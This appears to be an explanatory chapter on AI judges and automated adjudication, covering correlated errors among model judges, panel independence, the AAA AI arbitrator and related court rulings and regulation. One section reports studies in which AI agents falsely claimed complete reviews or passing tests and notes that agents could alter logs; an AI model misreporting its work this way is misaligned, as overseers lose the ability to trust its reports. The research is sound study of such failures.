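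Developers can use a fixed rule to help decide when a system abstains, rather than leaving it entirely to the model. In *MiniVer-V* (2026), a system for checking claims about short videos adds pieces of evidence until they reach a set threshold. If it runs out of evidence first, it returns "insufficient." Such rules can be too strict. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) examined 33 cases in which a system had wrongly answered "not enough information." The judge had declined to decide in 15 of them. In the other 18, it had reached a verdict, but a rule meant to make every verdict traceable to a passage had overridden it. Across ten judges, the rules removed a correct verdict more than twice as often as they produced one. The researchers found this only because they recorded the verdict before and after applying the rules.

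An agency also has to decide in advance which side loses when a claim isn't proven, and the choice may differ by issue. For instance, a claimant might have to prove that she is ill, while the agency has to prove that she lied about it.

Linna and Linna object to systems that skip burden-of-proof rules. They also hold that every step of a legal decision must be open to justification, so that the parties and the appeal courts can examine it. A claimant who loses because she had the burden of proof can see what was missing and perhaps supply it on appeal, but she has nothing to answer if she loses because a model rated her story at 48%. Human judges may also guess and then write reasons to fit, but those who do are evading the rule, and an agency can at least build an automated adjudicator to report when it has applied one.

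### How often models make the same mistake

An agency that doesn't trust one AI judge could ask several, but different models often make the same mistakes.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while chance would predict 33%. Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

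Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-choice questions correctly. If their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is right about 98% of the time. Now suppose that when one is wrong, the other is also wrong half the time, and that when both are wrong, they choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. An answer they agree on is then right about 92% of the time. That is still more reliable than one model's answer, but the risk of error is about four times as large as it would be if their errors were independent.

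Shared errors may also help explain why AI judges accept so much. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same one. Similarly, *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a source's errors influence a model more when they resemble errors the model was already likely to make.

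### What a panel of judges adds

A common measure of a panel's independence uses r, the average correlation between its members' mistakes. It is 0 if the mistakes are unrelated and 1 if all members go wrong on the same cases. For n judges:

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. The correlation between the judges was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more judges at that correlation could not raise the figure above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong. However, the study counted as correct whichever answer most of 100 human readers had chosen, and many of the sentences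 were ambiguous, so some of these unanimous "errors" may be defensible readings.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more agreement on wrong answers. Models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The table compares majority votes with the best single judge in both studies.

| Task | Judges | Majority vote | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
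| Whether one sentence follows from another, first set | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another, second set | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Which of two explanations fits a story | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the panels, because the researchers needed the correct answers to know which judge was best. On Kohli's first set, the average judge was right 67.5% of the time, so an agency that picked one judge at random would, on average, have gained 4.5 percentage points by using the panel instead.

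Better models still share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses. The three judges averaged 92% accuracy, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so together they provided only about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Some of that correlation could come from mistakes in the answer key, since good judges would all disagree with a wrong label.

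Hossain and colleagues also combined six leading models with five small ones, which made different errors. This doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. But GPT, Claude and Grok did better on their own, at 93.3%. The value of a second judge therefore depends on its accuracy as well as its independence.

If some judges are better than others, the good ones should count for more. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, estimate each judge's reliability without any human labels. Their judges compare texts two at a time, such as 16 summaries of the same news article. The model assumes that each text i has a quality sᵢ and each judge k a noise level σₖ, and that:

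probability that judge k prefers text i to text j = 1 / (1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)/σₖ))

A judge with a low noise level, σ, separates good texts from bad ones sharply, while one with a high σ gives preference probabilities close to 50%. The method finds the text qualities and judge noise levels that best fit all the comparisons. Judges that often contradict themselves, for instance by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, tend to get a high σ and count for less. On standard tests, the resulting rankings matched human ratings better than a plain average of the judges did.

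However, a judge can be consistent and wrong. If most of the panel prefers confident writing, the method will treat that preference as quality and rate the judges who share it as the most reliable. The method deals with careless judges, but an agency would still need some cases with known answers to find a mistake that all the judges make.

Disagreement may be a panel's most useful output. In about half of the cases where Xu's three-model panel wrongly picked a side, two judges had outvoted a third that declined to pick one. When Xu let the panel pick a side only if no judge answered "conflicting," such errors fell from 18.7% to 10.0% of the conflicting claims, but accuracy on one-sided claims also fell, from 78% to 67%. Like Jain and colleagues' veto, this rule raises the standard of proof, so some true claims fail.

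### Models that see each other's answers

Judges who start with different views can lose their independence if they talk before deciding. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, had four small open models answer questions about common misconceptions, such as whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. The models then answered again after seeing statements attributed to six other people. A separate program estimated the probability that each new answer endorsed a particular false claim.

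False endorsement averaged 0.14 without any other answers. It rose to 0.26 when all six people made the false claim, and to 0.40 when one of them also had a title such as "team leader," though nobody gave reasons or evidence. When all six were correct, it fell to 0.09. This drop is smaller than the rise to 0.26 partly because false endorsement could fall by at most 0.14.

The effect was less predictable for models acting as judges than for models giving answers. Guerra and colleagues showed six judges the same answers with and without the six people's views. Mistral 7B gave higher ratings when the people were right and lower ones when they were wrong, while GPT-4o, GPT-5.4-mini and two others did the opposite. An agency that uses a panel should therefore have each judge record its verdict before it sees the others' verdicts, much as police interview witnesses separately.

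### Records that a model did not write

The best corroboration for a model's claim usually comes from a source other than a model. This matters most for agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands and then report on their own work. Several kinds of records are at least partly independent of those reports.

| Source | What it can confirm | How it can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
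| Document from a third party | What someone else recorded | The model may quote it selectively |
| Tool output | What a command returned | The model's claim may go further than the output |
| Activity log | Which actions the model took | Actions outside the log leave no trace |
| Rerun calculation | That the same method gives the same result | A faulty method gives the same wrong result again |
| Machine-checked proof | That a conclusion follows from its assumptions | The formal statement may differ from the claim |

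Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, used logs to check the reports of 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The models had to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service, and state what they had covered. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, they left at least one file unopened. Of the reports on these incomplete reviews, 53% claimed that the review was complete, 28% didn't mention the gap, and 20% admitted it. Even if every complete review had been reported as complete, fewer than half of all claims of completeness would have been true. Models that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as models that had opened every file.

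Agents' admissions of failure seem more trustworthy than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared agents' final reports with records of what the agents had done. The records contradicted nine reports, all claiming success, and none of the 21 that admitted partial or total failure. The numbers are small, but the pattern makes sense if training rewards models for appearing to finish.

Some false reports describe an action that never happened. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) gives the example of an agent that wrote "All tests pass" when its log showed that it had only searched through the test files. Others overstate the result of a real action. In a case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent ran a program that checks code for errors and reported "All clean." The line it relied on showed only that the check had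 finished and changed nothing, not that it had found no errors. A log of commands would have confirmed that the check took place, but a judge would have needed to compare the claim with the output to catch the mistake.

Logs are less useful if the agent can alter them or switch them off. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) recommends digitally signing each log and checking it against keys and a saved copy of its state that another party holds, so that later changes can be detected. To check for missing entries, an auditor has to compare the log with a second record that the agent doesn't write, such as a website's list of the requests it received. This comparison won't reveal actions missing from both records.

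## Automated adjudicators in use and the rules they work under

Few AI judges handle real disputes so far, and the organizations that run them have published almost nothing about how often they are right. In a June 2026 speech on the website of the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2026), which represents judges in England and Wales, the speaker listed several obstacles to letting a model decide court cases, including that nobody had yet built the necessary models and tested them for reliability and bias. The speaker thought arbitration was different, because the parties choose their own procedure and can agree to let a machine decide.

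### An AI system that drafts arbitration awards

In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association launched its AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide on documents alone, as it announced in the American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), no major arbitration body had previously used AI to generate awards. The developers trained the system on more than 1,500 real construction awards and refined it with examples labeled by experts, according to HSF Kramer's *The AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator* (2025). The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) set out the procedure:

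1. Both parties agree to use the system. If either refuses, the case goes to ordinary arbitration.
2. The claimant files arguments and evidence, the respondent answers, and the claimant may reply. Each step normally takes up to ten business days.
3. The system summarizes the claims, evidence and legal authorities, and the parties check the summaries.
4. The system drafts an award with brief reasons.
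5. A human arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites the draft and signs the award.

Under the rules, the parties consent to a "preliminary decision" by the AI. The American Arbitration Association's product page, *AI Arbitrator*, instead describes a tool that makes no case decisions on its own. Both descriptions are defensible. The award has no force until a person signs it, but that person starts from a decision the system drafted.

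Past awards record what arbitrators concluded, which isn't always what happened on the building site. If arbitrators gave too much weight to confident statements, a model trained on their awards could learn to do the same.

### Written witnesses

Mayer Brown notes that the documents-only limit excludes cases that depend on testimony or credibility. The exclusion was partly deliberate. Bridget McCormack, the Association's president and a former chief justice of Michigan, said in The Verge's *The surprising case for AI judges* that the Association was not ready to have AI agents evaluate witness testimony. In a simple documents-only case, a contract gives one delivery date for steel beams and the delivery record shows a later one.

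Some questions of credibility remain. McCormack also said that the system accepts written testimony, such as affidavits and depositions. If a loading dock worker swears that the beams arrived a day later than the delivery record shows, the system or the arbitrator has to decide whether to believe the worker or the record. The rules set no standard of proof for that decision and provide no way to question the worker.

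McCormack expected a human arbitrator to take over if the parties found that they needed live testimony. But a two-party case leaves the platform only if both sides agree or the Association decides that the case doesn't fit, so a builder who thinks the dock worker is lying may need his opponent's consent to have the worker questioned. Otherwise he can only challenge the affidavit in writing, and the claimant makes the final submission unless the builder has filed a counterclaim. That could matter if the system, like the models tested for order effects, gives more weight to what comes last.

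A case also goes ahead if the respondent agrees to the procedure but files nothing. The system then has only one side's account, as in consultancy, so a burden of proof is especially important.

### What the parties and the arbitrator can check

The parties see the system's summaries but not its analysis of the key issues or its draft award. They can therefore correct a misread invoice, but if the system wrongly rates a foreman's statement as unreliable in its analysis, only the arbitrator can catch the mistake. After the award, the parties can ask only for corrections of clerical, typographical or calculation errors.

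The arbitrator normally has to finish within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments. The law firm Travers Smith would like to know whether human reviewers confirm or overturn the system's decisions. If reviewers changed few drafts, that could mean the drafts are good or that reviewers don't read them closely. The Association could test how closely its arbitrators read by planting errors in drafts for old cases and counting how many they notice.

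In March 2026 the American Arbitration Association (2026) also launched a Resolution Simulator, which lets one party to a construction dispute get a simulated decision based on the same reasoning and analysis as the AI arbitrator's. This should help people settle weak cases early, but it could also let them test different versions of their evidence. A party could submit a hesitant affidavit and then a firmer one, and keep the version that did better. Limits on repeated runs would make this harder, but lawyers are likely to adapt in any case. Cain, Spence and colleagues expect them to structure their submissions for AI readers, and foresee "AI research" developing much as research on juries did.

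### Few cases and no published accuracy figures

When McCormack spoke to The Verge in February 2026, the system had one case. Businesses filed almost 12,000 cases against each other with the American Arbitration Association in 2025, according to its *2025 AAA Annual Report*. The slow start is partly due to the opt-in rule, because few existing contracts mention an AI arbitrator and a party that benefits from delay has little reason to agree to a faster process.

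The system has since expanded from construction to commercial disputes, but it still handles only cases with two parties that are decided on documents alone. Before that expansion, the National Law Review reported that each claim was limited to $25,000 and that disputes between insurers and healthcare providers were planned next.

The Association advertises decisions that are 20–25% faster and 35–45% cheaper. Akin's *International Arbitration* attributed the same gain in speed to tests in February 2026, so real cases probably contributed little to the figure. Akin also reported a projection that a typical case would take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, a reduction of 40–50%, but neither speed figure measures accuracy.

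McCormack told the legal podcast Lawyerist in June 2026 that the Association launched the system only once it was confident that it performed at least as well as human arbitrators. She had earlier told The Verge that John Choi, a law professor, had compared the system with a human baseline and that the results were "excellent," but he had not yet published his white paper. If the baseline was the awards that human arbitrators would have made, a high score would show that the system agrees with them, including on any mistakes they share. Running the same case twice, once with a confident affidavit and once with a hesitant one, would better test how the system handles credibility.

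### Objection

Objection, a "private AI tribunal" for claims in the media, launched in spring 2026. Its founder, Aron D'Souza, had helped the investor Peter Thiel, one of Objection's backers, bring down the media company Gawker through a lawsuit. The site promised an affordable, evidence-based way to dispute what journalists publish. Parmar (2026) reports in *The Peter Thiel Ally Who Helped Kill Gawker Wanted to Save Journalism* that it went offline in late May.

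The claims it considered included one that the podcaster Joe Rogan had promoted "horse dewormer" as a cure for Covid-19, and Senator Bernie Sanders's statement that Benjamin Netanyahu is a war criminal. The drug in the first claim, ivermectin, is a medicine for people as well as horses, so the answer depends partly on whether "horse dewormer" is a fair description. The second claim requires a legal conclusion as well as facts. Whether a witness is honest is not the main question in either case, and a verdict of "true" or "false" would hide a choice about what the words mean.

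Critics worried about the effect on press freedom. Anonymous sources are particularly difficult for any tribunal of this kind, because an editor may know who a source is and how she learned what she says, while an AI judge that sees only the article can't check either. The judge could reasonably give her claim little weight, but not call the story false because she is unnamed. Otherwise, a newspaper might have to expose her to win. An answer of "unproven" would be fairer, though readers might still hold it against the story.

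D'Souza told Parmar that he took the site down to retool it after customers asked for more complex investigations and were willing to pay much more for them, but the notice on the site cited "feedback" and promised a "primary sourced future." Relying more on original documents would make verdicts easier to check, but it would also put reporters at a disadvantage when the only evidence of wrongdoing is an insider's account.

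### Software that reads faces and voices

Both systems worked from written material. Other developers have tried to detect lies from a person's face or voice, although demeanor is only weakly linked to lying.

The best-known European attempt was iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded research project that ran from 2016 to 2019, with trials in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. Travelers answered questions from an animated border guard while software looked for signs of deception in small facial movements. The project ended without border authorities adopting the system. Patrick Breyer, a member of the European Parliament, sued for access to its documents. The EU's courts granted him only partial access, partly to protect the developers' commercial interests, so outsiders still can't fully examine how the project assessed its own technology.

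From 2007, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions supported trials of software that analyzed benefit claimants' voices on the telephone for signs of risk. It dropped the idea in 2010 because the trials had not shown that the software worked consistently.

### Judgments that require a human decision

Courts have started to say how much of a decision a judge or arbitrator may leave to AI. *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude* (Milo, 2026) identifies the South African case *FJL v TGO* as the most detailed discussion so far. In that case, two parents disagreed about moving their children from a private school to a cheaper public one. In July 2026 three judges ruled that the children should stay where they were while the father sought permission to appeal.

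One of the three, Justice Ingrid Opperman, also examined the acting judge's earlier judgment, which contained 11 errors in its references to other cases, including a reference to a case that doesn't exist. She thought AI was the most plausible explanation for the invented case, but she did not find that the judge had used it. She wrote that judicial authority "must remain human, accountable and transparent," and that a judgment whose true author was a machine would violate the constitutional right to a fair hearing.

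Under this reasoning, a judge can't adopt a model's finding that a witness is lying without reaching that view herself. Milo, a lawyer, thinks judges may still use AI for research, summaries and perhaps help with drafting, as long as they check the output. But a summary can influence a credibility finding before the judge starts to assess the witness. If the model turns "I think it was him, but it was dark" into "she identified him," the judge will form her own opinion of testimony the witness never gave. So checking a summary used to assess credibility means comparing it with the witness's actual words.

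In 1999, as a trainee, Milo wrote the first draft of an arbitration award, and the losing side argued that the arbitrator had delegated the decision to him. South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal considered whether the arbitrator had exercised his own judgment, and upheld the award. The parties had agreed that the arbitrator could use an assistant, and Milo had drafted from the arbitrator's views of the case. In the American Association's system, the AI analyzes the issues first and the arbitrator then comments, so it is harder to tell whose judgment the award reflects.

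The Quebec Superior Court has gone further and set an award aside. According to Milo, it concluded that the arbitrator had effectively delegated the decision to an AI tool, which invented legal authorities had revealed. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* raises the question of how anyone could detect excessive reliance on AI without such glaring errors. A wrong credibility finding is much harder to spot than an invented case, because "the witness was unconvincing" reads the same whether a person or a model wrote it. To detect such reliance, a court would need the drafts or a record of what the arbitrator thought before seeing the model's answer.

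In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a man who lost an arbitration argued that the arbitrator had used ChatGPT to decide it. A U.S. federal court dismissed the case in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, without ruling on his claim. He had pointed to statements in the award that had no basis in the evidence, such as a claim that the children's game Roblox has horror elements. He also cited ChatGPT output that rated the award as probably AI-generated, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025). That output is weak evidence without a record of how often ChatGPT identifies AI-generated text correctly.

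Future challengers may not do much better. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) quotes David Horton, a law professor, who says American courts generally can't examine an arbitrator's reasoning. They can overturn an award if the arbitrator was biased, committed misconduct or exceeded their powers, and he doubts that one invented citation would be enough. An unreasonable decision to believe a witness would presumably be even harder to challenge. In January 2026 the California Senate passed a bill to stop arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI, and sent it to the Assembly. Horton thinks a complete ban on AI in arbitration could conflict with federal law.

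### Rules for the systems themselves

The EU's AI Act classifies AI used in the administration of justice as high-risk, as HSF Kramer point out. This covers systems that help judges research facts and apply the law, and similar systems in arbitration. Systems that help officials examine asylum claims, including the reliability of the evidence, are also high-risk, as are polygraphs and similar tools used by police or migration authorities. The Act does not ban lie detectors at borders, but it bans most systems that infer emotions at work or in schools, which would rule out some uses of the same technology in job interviews.

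Developers of high-risk systems must test them, examine the training data for bias, keep logs and state how accurate the systems are. They must also design the systems so that a person can understand their limits and override them. Accuracy is hard to measure for a system that assesses credibility, because an asylum agency rarely learns which applicants told the truth. A developer might instead report how often the system agrees with past decisions, though it was unclear from some of the Danish decisions whether the board had believed the applicant.

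The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk systems. This could help an applicant find out which part of her story an official doubted, if the explanation reflects the actual reasons for the decision.

Most of these duties do not apply yet, because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027, for uses such as courts, asylum and border control, and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products. Until then, an agency that buys such a system would have to demand this evidence itself.

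In the United States, a committee of the federal judiciary proposed Rule of Evidence 707 in August 2025 and took public comments until February 2026. On the normal timetable, the rule could not take effect before December 2027. It would cover machine output offered without an expert to explain it, if the same conclusion from a human expert would have to meet the reliability test for expert testimony. The judge would have to find that the output was based on sufficient data and reliable methods, and that the methods were applied reliably. Simple scientific instruments would be exempt.

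The proposal would make it harder to show a jury an AI system's assessment that a witness was lying, adding to existing limits on polygraphs and expert opinions about credibility. But it covers only evidence that a party offers in court. A judge who privately asked a model whether to believe the witness would not have to show that the model's method was reliable.
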